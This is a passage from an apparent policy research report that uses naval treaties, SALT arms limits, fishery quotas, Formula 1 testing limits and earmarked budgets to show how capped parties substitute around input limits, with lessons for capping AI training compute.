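The negotiators had tried to go further. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, recounts that France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then felt unable to limit its cruisers and destroyers, which were its main defence against submarines. The United States might have resolved this by guaranteeing French security, but it refused. The Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for limits on the size of each ship.

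### Cruisers built to the limit

During the First World War a cruiser normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. After 1922 navies built so many 10,000-ton cruisers that people called them treaty cruisers. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the defence website GlobalSecurity, observes that the 10,000-ton limit had become a minimum as well as a maximum.

By November 1928 the British Empire had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers and was building six more, while the United States was building eight, according to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1928). The US Senate was considering another 15. But the same figures show that the British cruiser total had fallen from 112 in 1914 to 51, and the American total from 35 to 32. Navies were adding large new cruisers while getting rid of old ones, so a count of new ships exaggerates the build-up.

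Some of the new ships also had nothing to do with the treaty. Hansard (1925) records that Japan had laid down 19 cruisers since the end of the First World War, against five for the British Empire. The war ended more than three years before the treaty, and Japan's 1920 building plan already included twelve cruisers.

The American navy had wanted large cruisers before the conference too. In 1920 a rear admiral proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers to the General Board, the senior officers who advised on ship design. American officers had admired Britain's Hawkins class, which weighed 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Hughes followed the board's advice when he proposed the limits on individual ships, so the treaty permitted almost exactly the cruiser American admirals already wanted.

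### How much the cruisers replaced

The displacement rate for the new cruisers depends on what a navy would have built without the treaty. American naval experts at the conference hoped for 820,000 tons of capital ships, 295,000 more than the limit allowed. A later treaty allowed the United States 18 large cruisers, or 180,000 tons. If all of them replaced capital ships, the displacement rate is 61 percent, measured in tons. If ten would have been built anyway, it is 27 percent.

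The result depends heavily on how large a battle fleet the United States would have built without the limit. *On the General Board of the Navy*, a study of the board's role in arms limitation, reports that the board first proposed American and British battle fleets of 1,000,000 tons each. If the United States would have built that much, the eight extra cruisers replaced only 17 percent of the loss. But Hughes doubted that the public would accept heavy arms spending. If Congress would have stopped at 625,000 tons, the same cruisers replaced 80 percent.

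Comparing tonnage also overstates how well cruisers replaced battleships. Cruisers could patrol trade routes and scout for the fleet, but a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns had little chance against a 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns. The race in battleships slowed, and cruisers did not restore the fighting power the navies had given up.

Not all the money went to other ships, either. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives cut the American navy's budget for 1923 by $100 million, partly because it expected savings from scrapping ships under the treaty. The navy could not spend that money on cruisers instead.

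Aircraft carriers were a better substitute in the long run. The treaty capped them too, but left plenty of room to develop them. It allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, and most of that was unused, according to a U.S. Navy history, while its battleship allowance was nearly full. Each navy could also convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. In the Second World War, carriers largely replaced battleships as the most important ships in a fleet.

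### Geneva and London

In September 1925 a New Zealand newspaper, now in the Papers Past archive, called the lack of a limit on ships of 10,000 tons or less the "really significant fact" about the conference. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to negotiate such a limit.

Britain and the United States could not agree on what to count. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, mostly small, to guard trade routes around the world. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and wanted larger ships that could sail far without refuelling, so it preferred a limit on total tonnage, of at most 400,000 tons. Britain proposed 15 heavy cruisers and 55 light ones, with new light cruisers limited to 7,500 tons, which would have forced the United States to accept smaller ships than it wanted. At full size, these 70 ships would have come to 562,500 tons, so the American limit would have forced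 Britain to accept fewer.

American shipbuilders calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them $54 million, and they had a lobbyist in Geneva. The conference there ended without a treaty, but Fanning thinks the lobbyist made little difference.

Three years later, with the world economy in collapse, the same three countries reached a compromise in London. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers by the size of their guns and sets a separate limit for each kind:

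| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers, guns up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| All cruisers | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |

The treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. The United States could give up any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. If it exchanged all three, its total cruiser tonnage would rise to 338,998 tons, almost exactly the British figure. The negotiators probably worked backwards from equal totals instead of comparing how well the ships fought.

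The London Treaty also limited destroyers and submarines, and it extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to carriers of any size. The Washington Treaty's definition had covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the total. The London Treaty still exempted ships of up to 600 tons, and ships of up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and unable to launch torpedoes, but a navy could not have replaced a cruiser by building more of these.

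### Large ships with smaller guns

The American, British and Japanese navies responded with light cruisers about as large and powerful as heavy ones. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, gives USS Brooklyn as an example and notes that a light cruiser could still weigh up to 10,000 tons.

The smaller gun was a good substitute. According to studies for the General Board in the 1920s, a crew could load a 100-pound six-inch shell by hand, while a 250-pound eight-inch shell had to be loaded by machinery, which was slower. The six-inch gun could score more hits, although the eight-inch gun fired a greater weight of metal and was slightly more accurate at long range. At the time, the board argued that a 10,000-ton ship should carry the heavier gun. The six-inch gun became much more attractive once the treaty limited heavy cruisers.

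This time the substitute counted towards a limit. The United States had an allowance of 143,500 tons, enough for at most 14 light cruisers of 10,000 tons, and each one left less tonnage for smaller ships. The navies could recover much of the firepower they had lost, but they could not keep adding cruisers as the Washington Treaty had allowed.

The next treaty, in 1936, limited new light cruisers to 8,000 tons and stopped construction of heavy cruisers for five years. It also barred new capital ships under 17,500 tons, according to the official text held by the National Library of New Zealand. This left a wide gap between the largest new cruiser and the smallest new capital ship, so a navy could not get around the cruiser limit by building a slightly larger ship.

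### The cost of counting more ships

Each extension of the limits made agreement harder. All five countries had accepted the Washington limits, but France and Italy stayed out of the London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The remaining three therefore insisted on an escape clause that let any of them exceed its limits if it thought that warship construction by a country outside these limits threatened its security. The others could then increase theirs in proportion.

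The London compromise led to the assassination of Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, according to Fanning. Japan later demanded equality in several kinds of ship. Its delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The treaty that followed limited the size of individual ships but no longer set totals. Extending the limits to more ships was only one cause of the breakdown. Japan had also occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its military had become much more powerful.

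Checking compliance was comparatively simple because a navy could hardly hide a ship for the years it took to build, though it could lie about the ship's exact weight. The London Treaty required each navy to report a new ship's type, size and largest gun within a month of laying it down, and again within a month of completing it, but did not provide for inspections.

### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT, began between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1969. In May 1972 the two signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

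| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |

Either side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, so the totals could not rise. This one-for-one exchange was crude because an old land-based missile with one warhead counted the same as a new submarine missile with several.

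The two governments counted launchers mainly because they could verify the number. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Mobile missiles were harder to count, so the United States wanted to ban them, according to the official American account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). It failed to get a ban into the agreement and instead declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

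The agreement also let both sides modernise their missiles, so they could fit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that travel on one missile but can each hit a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), an American government briefing, says that MIRVs would take the Minuteman force, the main American land-based missiles, from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs, so its 2,358 launchers could attack at most about 2,358 separate targets.

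### Whether SALT I caused the extra warheads

American MIRVs would very likely have spread without the agreement. The United States had tested them before the talks began, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. Its number of launchers had not changed since 1967 and, according to the briefing, it had no plans to build more on land. The freeze therefore hardly constrained the United States, and the extra warheads were not a response to losing launchers. SALT I failed to limit MIRVs because the negotiators had left them out.

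The freeze may have constrained the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the number of Soviet land-based missiles grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, or about 200 a year. Another five years at that rate would have added 1,000 launchers. The briefing claims this as a success but concedes that the Soviet Union might have stopped anyway. Its writers were also defending an agreement their own government had just signed, so 1,000 is best treated as an upper estimate of the number the freeze prevented.

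Limiting launchers also became more valuable once each could carry more warheads. If the Soviet Union had built another 1,000 launchers and later put five warheads on each, it would have had 5,000 more warheads. A limit on launchers therefore keeps the total lower than it would otherwise be, even if the number of warheads on each launcher keeps rising.

The United States could safely leave MIRVs out of the limits while only it had them. Once the Soviet Union developed its own, it could fit them to more launchers than the United States had. *SALT Treaties* concludes that leaving MIRVs unrestricted undercut both SALT I and the agreement that followed.

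### SALT II

In November 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework for a second treaty. It would limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*.

The framework still left room for many more warheads. If a side had 2,400 launchers with one warhead each and put five on each of 1,320 of them, its total would rise to 7,680. But the framework did limit MIRVs, the main thing SALT I had left unrestricted.

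To check the new limit, each side needed to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs. A joint draft of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, addressed this problem in a separate protocol. The final treaty counted launchers by type. Under an agreed statement, reproduced by Law Insider, if either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRV missile, every launcher of that type counted as having MIRVs. Nobody had to look inside a missile, but a side could use up its MIRV allowance on missiles that carried only one warhead.

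Negotiations slowed soon after 1974. The main disputes were over cruise missiles and whether to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, so the two sides were again arguing about what belonged in the total. They signed SALT II in June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. The two sides did not sign a treaty limiting the total number of warheads until 1991, and it relied on detailed data exchanges and inspections of missile sites.

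### Ships, warheads and chips

The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits from battleships to cruisers. The delay did less harm because cruisers took years to build, and the United States had finished no 10,000-ton cruisers by late 1928. Companies can switch chips from training to inference within hours, so a regulator that capped training and waited even one year to address inference could miss most of the substitution.

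A navy that scrapped a battleship also could not decide on its own to spend the savings on a cruiser, because a legislature had to pay for the new ship and could keep the money instead. An AI company under a training cap keeps both its chips and its budget, so more of the freed compute will probably go to other uses inside the company.

MIRVs are a closer parallel to better algorithms, because they got more out of each launcher and would have spread even without a treaty limit. But the weight a missile can lift limits how many warheads it can carry, and nobody knows of a similarly clear limit for algorithms.

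One way to deal with quick changes of use is to follow the SALT II counting rule and count every cluster capable of a large training run as if it were training. Inspectors would not have to work out what each chip was doing. But the rule would also count many chips that serve customers, and because those chips earn the company's revenue, it would be a heavier burden than the missile rule was.

States also care about relative strength, so some substitution is harmless. If Britain and the United States each build ten cruisers, neither gains much on the other. Two AI companies that both replace training with inference may also keep their relative positions, but if the cap was meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, it has failed for both companies.

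A national government can extend a cap without the companies' consent, whereas the naval and missile negotiators needed each other's agreement. An international cap such as MIRI's would need governments to agree again whenever developers found a new substitute, unless the original agreement let someone revise the count. The naval powers needed three conferences to limit cruiser tonnage, and by then two of the original five did not accept the limit.

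## Limits on fishing effort and on Formula 1 aerodynamic testing

Fisheries agencies and the governing body of Formula 1 both began by limiting inputs, and both changed their limits after boat owners and racing teams adapted. They can revise their rules every year, while states may need a decade to renegotiate a treaty. The Formula 1 rules are also a direct precedent for a compute cap, because they limit how much computing each team may use to design its car.

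### Why fewer boats can catch as many fish

Fish in the sea belong to nobody until someone catches them. If one boat leaves a fish to breed, another boat may take it, so governments limit fishing to protect the stock. Many began by limiting fishing effort, which is the boats, gear and time that go into the catch. They issued a fixed number of licences, limited the length of vessels or opened the fishery for only part of the year.

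Each of these rules leaves other inputs unrestricted. The owner of a licensed boat can fit a stronger engine to reach the fish sooner, buy larger nets, or hire enough crew to fish around the clock. If the rule limits length, the owner can build a wider and deeper boat.

Suppose 100 equal boats share a total catch of 1,000 tons, and the agency closes the fishery once they have taken it. An owner who makes one boat 20 percent more effective will catch nearly 12 tons instead of 10, at the expense of the other owners. Once all 100 have done the same, each catches 10 tons again, but at a higher cost and in a shorter season. If the agency limits only the number of boats and not the total catch, the fleet may take up to 20 percent more fish.

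### Salmon licences in British Columbia

In 1969 the Canadian government limited salmon licences in British Columbia under the Davis Plan. According to NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), the government issued 5,870 Class A licences, one for each vessel with a recorded catch of at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in the 1967 or 1968 season. Vessels with smaller catches received Class B licences, which expired when the vessel was retired. Owners could sell Class A licences.

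The plan produced a smaller fleet with more capital, as Hakai Magazine's *Fishery Closures and the Ghosts of Past Mistakes* describes. By the 1980s British Columbia's entire commercial fleet, including boats that fished for other species, had shrunk by 1,000 vessels, or 13 percent, to 6,700. The remaining boats had to become only 15 percent more effective to make up for the loss. The required gain was probably even smaller, since the plan was designed to remove the least productive boats first.

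In 1996 the Canadian government was still trying to shrink the salmon fleet, this time by half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Waters*. It bought back licences and tied each remaining licence to a particular area and type of gear. Licence holders in British Columbia had previously been able to use more than one type of gear, according to CFEC, the Alaskan state commission that limits entry to fisheries. Two years later the government made C$400 million available for the salmon fishery, including at least C$100 million for another round of buybacks.

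These figures don't show how much of the excess came from stronger boats. Salmon had also become scarcer, so even an unchanged fleet would have been too large by 1996.

### The halibut derby

The evidence from halibut is clearer. The International Pacific Halibut Commission, a joint American and Canadian body, set a total catch for each area and chose season dates to keep boats within it. But anyone could enter the fishery in Alaska, and the Commission had to shorten the American season from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 days in 1980, an average cut of 28 percent a year. Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on training compute in much the same way.

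By the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing one another in openings of two or three days, known as derbies. EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a summary by an environmental group that favours quotas, reports that the boats landed the whole commercial catch limit of about 43 million pounds in those few days. CFEC also mentions safety problems for small vessels when an opening fell in bad weather.

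Part of the reason was that more boats had joined the fishery. A 1979 agreement between Canada and the United States shut Canadian boats out of Alaskan waters, but American boats took their place and the season did not get longer, according to the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC 1993). The Commission attributes the continued decline to both more vessels and better efficiency.

Canada's experience helps to separate the effect of newcomers from that of stronger boats. In 1979 the Canadian government limited its halibut fleet to 435 licensed vessels, so newcomers without a licence can't explain why the season in British Columbia still fell from 61 days in 1982 to 10 in 1990. By then no boat could fish for more than 6 of those days. If the total catch had stayed the same, the fleet would have been catching about six times as much per day. Stronger boats don't explain all of this,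 because the catch limit changed from year to year and some licence holders may have started fishing more often.

### Quotas on the catch

Canada introduced individual halibut quotas in 1991, and the United States did the same in Alaska in 1995. A quota gives its owner a share of each year's total catch. If the total is 40 million pounds, an owner with 0.01 percent may land 4,000 pounds. Nobody else can take that share by getting to the fish first, so a stronger engine is worth buying only if it makes fishing cheaper or safer.

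The seasons became longer immediately:

| Waters | Season in 1982 | Before quotas | First year of quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 61 days | 10 days (1990) | 7 months (1991) |
| Central Gulf of Alaska | 11 days | 2 days (1993) | 8 months (1995) |

The change lasted in Alaska, where the season ran for about eight months or more every year from 1995 to 2012, according to official dates from the US agency NOAA Fisheries (2012).

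The United States and Canada limited the total halibut catch before they introduced individual quotas. The limit protected the fish, but boat owners still had to race for a share of the catch until governments divided it among them. If a government capped an AI industry's total compute without dividing it among companies, each company would have a similar reason to use as much as possible before the others did.

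Quotas, in turn, can encourage owners to discard fish. If an agency counts only the fish brought ashore, and large halibut sell for more per pound than small ones, an owner has a reason to throw the small ones back and fill the quota with large ones. Many discarded fish die, so the boats can kill more fish than the quota allows while the recorded catch stays within it. To prevent this, the agency has to monitor boats at sea, for instance with observers or cameras, as well as weigh fish in port.

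Quota ownership can also be concentrated. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that in November 1995, about 57 percent of the people who held Alaskan halibut quota together owned less than 11 percent of it. Since that was the programme's first year, the inequality probably came mainly from how the government had handed out the shares, not from later sales. But sales can concentrate ownership further over time. National Observer reports that large seafood processing companies hold much of the quota and many of the licences in British Columbia. Concentrated ownership changes who profits from the catch but doesn't weaken the limit on it.

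### A joint allowance for wind tunnels and computing

A Formula 1 car's speed depends heavily on how air flows around it. Teams test designs with scale models in wind tunnels or with computer simulations of the airflow, called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). In 2014 the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs the sport, brought limits on both into its own regulations. The new limits were nearly a third of what an earlier agreement among the teams had allowed, according to *F1's new aero restrictions* (alley, 2013).

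The FIA did not set two independent limits. The FIA's *2014 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2013) joined them in one formula:

W ≤ 30 × (1 − C/30)

W is the average number of hours per week that a team runs air through the tunnel at more than 15 metres per second. C is the average computing power it uses for simulations, in teraflops (trillions of FLOP per second). Both averages cover eight weeks.

A team that used no simulation could run its wind tunnel for 30 hours a week. Each teraflop of computing it used for simulation reduced that limit by one hour, so a team that used 30 teraflops had no tunnel time. Teams could replace one kind of test with the other, but a team that did more of one had to do less of the other. A limit on tunnel hours alone would have let a rich team buy as many computers as it liked.

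The formula works only if the exchange rate is about right. If simulations become twice as informative per teraflop and the rate stays the same, teams can learn more without exceeding the limit. The FIA planned to revise the computing limit every three years to reflect changes in hardware and costs. By 2020 the limits were 25 hours and 25 teraflops, so the exchange rate was still one to one.

The FIA exempted simulations of old designs from its limits so that teams could check that their simulation methods were accurate. Digital Engineering quotes an engineer who wished for a second computer cluster to run these exempt simulations. Under the 2014 rules, a design had to be more than 12 months old to qualify, but by 2020 the FIA had raised this to 30 months, which made the results less useful for the current car.

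Teams could also spend their allowance on future cars, so the FIA has banned early testing before major changes to the technical rules. Cooper (2023) reported in *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing* that teams could not do wind tunnel or CFD work on their 2026 cars until January 2025.

### Chips built for the count

Under the 2014 rules, a team counted the theoretical peak speed of the chips it used, even if they ran slower. The FIA later spelled out the full calculation, which multiplies the number of cores (the separate processors on a chip) by their clock speed and by the most FLOP each core can do per clock cycle.

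High Power Media's *CFD*, an article by Rob Lewis, gives the example of an Intel chip with six cores, each running at 3.4 billion cycles a second and doing six FLOP per cycle. The chip's peak is therefore about 122 billion FLOP per second. A team with an allowance of 20 teraflops could run 163 of these chips continuously.

But CFD programs often wait for data from memory, so a chip may use only part of its peak speed even though the full peak counts toward the limit. Teams therefore wanted chips with a lower peak that were nearly as fast in practice. Lewis imagines a chip with 25 percent less theoretical peak speed but only 5 percent less real speed. A team could then do 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, times as much work within the same limit.

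The chip maker AMD went much further around 2012, when it made a version of one of its processors with limited floating-point performance, nicknamed Fangio after the racing driver. SoyaCincau's *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win* (2022) reports that AMD made it for Ferrari, which it sponsored, and limited each core to 2 FLOP per cycle. This let Ferrari do up to four times as much CFD work as its rivals. The FIA rated some Intel cores of that generation at 8 FLOP per cycle, which would explain the factor of four if each AMD core did as much useful work as an Intel one, but the real advantage was probably smaller. A decade later, Nvidia similarly designed its H20 around the American export rules.

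The Next Platform reported that another team, Force India, had a cluster of more than 7,000 cores, with specialised AMD chips tuned for the 25-teraflop limit. If the cluster's peak was 25 teraflops, each core counted as less than 3.6 billion FLOP per second, about a sixth as much as a core in Lewis's Intel chip. Force India could therefore run nearly six times as many of these cores as Intel ones within the limit, although each may have been slower.

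Teams also tuned their software to need fewer calculations and searched old results for useful information. Lewis writes that most of them avoided simulating how the airflow changes from moment to moment, which takes much more computing than calculating an average. They also made less use of programs that search for the best shape automatically. He was unhappy that teams were discarding good computers to buy chips that suited the count, so the limit wasn't saving them money, and that their methods were becoming less useful to carmakers.

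### From teraflops to core-hours

The FIA's *2018 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017) introduced a different count, which multiplied the number of cores by their clock speed in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second) and by the hours they ran. FLOP did not affect this count. A thousand cores running at 3 gigahertz for all 1,344 hours of an eight-week period used about 4 million units of the maximum 10 million.

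Under this count, a team gained nothing by limiting a chip's floating-point performance. At the same time, the FIA closed two other workarounds by barring teams from passing the calculations on to graphics processors and requiring hardware makers to offer the hardware to every team. Teams could keep using the old count for computers they had registered by 1 January 2017, so they did not have to discard equipment bought under the old rules.

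The new count gave teams a reason to buy chips that do as much as possible in each clock cycle, almost the opposite of the Fangio. Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices* reported that Mercedes got 20 percent more performance than from its old system by switching to newer AMD processors. The figure comes from a promotional case study by AMD. Even so, the gain from choosing hardware to suit the count seems to have been much smaller than under the old count.

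The FIA has since dealt with other ways teams could choose hardware to get more computing out of the same count. Memory doesn't slow down when a core does, so a core with a slow clock wastes fewer counted cycles waiting for data. Under the current rules, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), teams may not declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard speed. The FIA also plans to allow graphics processors from 2028. Their cores are very different from those of ordinary processors, so the FIA will probably have to change the count again.

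Machine learning may be the next substitute. A model trained on past simulations can estimate the airflow around a new design with very little calculation. The 2026 rules count machine learning on simulation results as a restricted simulation, but the computing limit still covers only the solver, the program that calculates the airflow.

Anyone who caps AI compute will also have to choose what to count. A limit on theoretical peak FLOP would encourage companies to buy chips that run closer to their peak, while a limit on chip-hours would encourage them to buy the fastest chips. The FIA could ban special hardware because ten teams with similar needs can all use the same processors. A government would find such a ban much harder to impose on the AI industry, where several companies design their own chips.

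### Separate limits and a handicap

The FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2021) ended the exchange between wind tunnels and computing:

| Rules | Wind tunnel | Computing | Exchange between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | At most 30 hours a week | At most 30 teraflops | Yes |
| 2020 | At most 25 hours a week | At most 10 million units, or 25 teraflops on older hardware | Yes |
| 2021 | 80 hours in eight weeks | 6 million units and 2,000 new designs in eight weeks | No |

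Eighty hours in eight weeks is 10 hours a week, and under the formula in the FIA's *2020 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2020), a team that used its tunnel for that long could use exactly 6 million units of computing. So at the standard allowance, the FIA kept one of the combinations of tunnel time and computing that the old formula had permitted and abolished the others. Teams that had relied more on their tunnels gained computing and lost tunnel time.

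The limit of 2,000 new designs is closer to a limit on results. A faster chip lets a team simulate each design in more detail or get the answer sooner, but not try more designs. Simon Williams, who was in charge of aerodynamics software at Mercedes, expected this limit to have one of the largest effects on his team's work.

The FIA can't limit the speed of the cars the way a fishery limits the catch, because the teams compete on speed. Instead it adjusts each team's testing allowance to its results. Since 2022 the champions have received 70 percent of the standard allowance and the team in tenth place 115 percent. If a team finds a substitute for testing and wins because of it, its allowance shrinks, even if the FIA never identifies the substitute.

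This works because a championship has an agreed ranking. Fish catches are also easy to weigh. To limit what AI models can do, instead of the compute that goes into them, a regulator would first need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily influence.

### The cost cap and Red Bull

In 2021 the FIA also capped each team's annual spending. The basic cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023. Computers for CFD count towards the cap, so a team that buys more of them has less money for car parts or engineers. In effect, the cap works like the joint allowance, but it covers most of a team's work and uses market prices instead of a fixed exchange rate.

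The cap excludes some costs, including drivers' pay, the pay of the three other highest-paid staff, marketing and engines. So a rich team can still use its money to hire a better driver or a famous designer.

Red Bull exceeded its 2021 spending cap of £118 million by £1.864 million, or 1.6 percent, according to Formula 1's *Red Bull enter Agreement with FIA over breach of 2021 Financial Regulations*. The FIA acknowledged that the excess would have been about £0.43 million, or 0.37 percent, if the team had accounted correctly for a tax credit. It found no evidence that Red Bull had acted in bad faith.

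The dispute was about which costs counted toward the cap. The FIA corrected Red Bull's figures in 13 areas, including sick pay, catering and the value of unused parts, according to Sports Illustrated's *Red Bull, FIA Agreement Details Released After F1 Cost Cap Breach* (2022). Catering does not make a car faster, but for every pound of catering a team leaves out of its accounts, it can spend another pound on the car without exceeding the cap.

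All the other teams kept to the cap in 2021, but their accounts don't show how much money they moved into the exempt categories. Williams and Aston Martin broke only procedural rules, and Williams paid $25,000 for filing its accounts late, according to Formula 1's *How the FIA Cost Cap story unfolded*.

Red Bull had to pay a $7 million fine and accept 10 percent less wind-tunnel and CFD testing for a year. The fine was more than three times the overspend, but Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* notes that it did not count towards the cost cap. Red Bull could therefore pay it without spending less on the car.

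The loss of testing was harder to make up for, because the team could not buy more. As champion, Red Bull was allowed 70 percent of the standard allowance, and the penalty reduced this to 63 percent. It could simulate 1,260 new designs in each period instead of 1,400, while the team that finished second could simulate 1,500. Overspending can speed up a car's development, and the testing cut took away some of the team's capacity to develop its car.

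The FIA uses the same principle within the testing limits. Under the 2021 rules, a team that exceeded a limit would lose at least ten times the excess from its later allowance. If it made 325 wind tunnel runs when 320 were allowed, it could make at most 270 in the next period.

It's hard to tell how much the penalty hurt Red Bull. The team won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, but it had probably designed much of that car before the penalty began in late October 2022. It lost the teams' championship to McLaren in 2024, though its rivals had improved for many reasons besides the penalty.

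The penalty also came too late to change the season in which Red Bull overspent. The FIA announced the breach in October 2022, the day after Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen won his second title in a row. He kept both titles, and the settlement ruled out a deduction of points.

If a developer exceeded a compute cap, a government could cut its allowance for the following year, which would hurt more than a fine if compute was scarce. But the developer would still have the model it had produced with the extra compute, which could be more valuable than a Formula 1 title. It could use that model for research while it served the penalty.

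## What happens to earmarked money in public budgets

Governments have earmarked money for schools, roads and health care for decades. Because governments publish their accounts, economists can estimate how much other funding for the same purpose is displaced, usually in cents per earmarked dollar. The estimates range from full displacement to none.

### A budget of 100

Suppose an organisation has a budget of 100 and would spend 10 of it on safety without any rule. Requiring it to spend at least 8 on safety changes nothing. Requiring at least 15 adds only 5 to safety spending, which the organisation takes from whatever it values least.

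A gift differs from a floor because it makes the recipient richer. If a donor gives an organisation 5 on condition that it goes to safety, the organisation can withdraw up to 5 of its own money from safety. How much it withdraws depends on how it would spend an extra 5 of untied money. If it has a budget of 100 and prefers to spend a tenth of whatever it has on safety, the gift raises its preferred safety spending from 10 to 10.5. It therefore withdraws 4.5 of its own money, and the gift adds only 0.5 to safety.

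| Gift tied to safety | Own money left in safety | Total for safety | Displaced per dollar of gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 90 cents |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 90 cents |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 50 cents |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 25 cents |

Once the gift exceeds about 11, the organisation has no money of its own left to withdraw, and the donor's condition begins to bind.

An earmarked gift has the same effect as an untied one if the recipient already spends more than the earmark on the purpose and treats all money alike. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, derives the same condition for an American state that receives a highway grant. As long as the state still adds its own tax money to the grant, it should spend the grant as it would any other income. Each earmarked dollar displaces a full dollar of the recipient's own spending on the purpose if the recipient also wants to spend the same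 amount on it however rich it becomes.

### Lottery money for schools

Many American states earmark lottery profits for education. States spend far more on schools than they earmark, as *Does Earmarking Matter?* points out, so a legislature could easily offset the earmark by cutting other school funding. If legislators treated all money alike, the earmark would have no effect on school budgets.

Earmarking does seem to raise spending on the chosen purpose. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) tracks spending in the 38 states with lotteries, 16 of which earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. Between 50 and 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached the schools, so displacement was 30 to 50 cents. *Does Earmarking Matter?* finds that an earmarked dollar of profit raised education spending by about 36 cents more than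 a non-earmarked one. That difference is the effect of earmarking, unless the states that earmark would have favoured schools anyway.

Money can also shift between programs within the earmarked purpose. *Supplement or Supplant?*, by Bell, Wehde and Stucky, examines lottery earmarks for higher education. In an article for the think tank Brookings, they explain that they used data from all 50 states between 1990 and 2009, and that few, if any, safeguards stop states from using this money to replace their own. Total state funding for higher education rose slightly, which on its own would suggest that the earmark had worked. Scholarships for good grades rose a lot, but aid for students in financial need fell.

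### The flypaper effect

Most studies have found that each dollar granted to a government raises its spending by between 25 cents and a full dollar, with most estimates near the top of that range. When a state's tax base grows, government spending rises by only about 5 to 10 percent of the extra money available, according to a 1995 review by James Hines and Richard Thaler cited in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon 2003). The two effects should be similar if governments treat all money alike. Arthur Okun called the larger effect of grants the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it hits.

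One explanation is that voters don't know about the grant. They would prefer lower taxes, but officials who want a larger budget can spend the money instead. Knight recounts that economists studying Oregon school districts found this kind of illusion, and that it raised education spending by about a dollar for each dollar granted.

Officials may also think of money in separate accounts, as many households do, and feel that a school grant belongs to schools. The 36 cents in the lottery study fit this explanation, since the label changed legislators' spending decisions without restricting them.

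Other explanations depend on how the grant works. If the federal government pays 80 percent of the cost of a road, the state gets a dollar of road for 20 cents. That lower price gives the state a reason to build more, even if it treats all money alike. According to Knight, one researcher found that the flypaper effect disappeared from a welfare programme once he accounted for such prices. Agencies may also favour communities that offer to put in more of their own money, which can make an ordinary grant work like one that pays a share of the cost.

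Finally, the flypaper effect could be partly a statistical mistake, because places that want to spend more on something may also be better at getting grants for it. A donor could count on voters' ignorance or officials' habits to keep some of a gift going to its intended purpose, but this correlation would not have that effect.

### Highway grants

Boston's Big Dig, which moved an elevated highway underground, shows how the mistake can arise. The governor's administration planned the project in 1983, and the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who came from Massachusetts, secured federal money for it in 1985. Highway grants to Massachusetts and the state's highway spending then rose together. But the state wanted the project before it got the money, so nobody can tell from the increase how much it would have spent without the grant.

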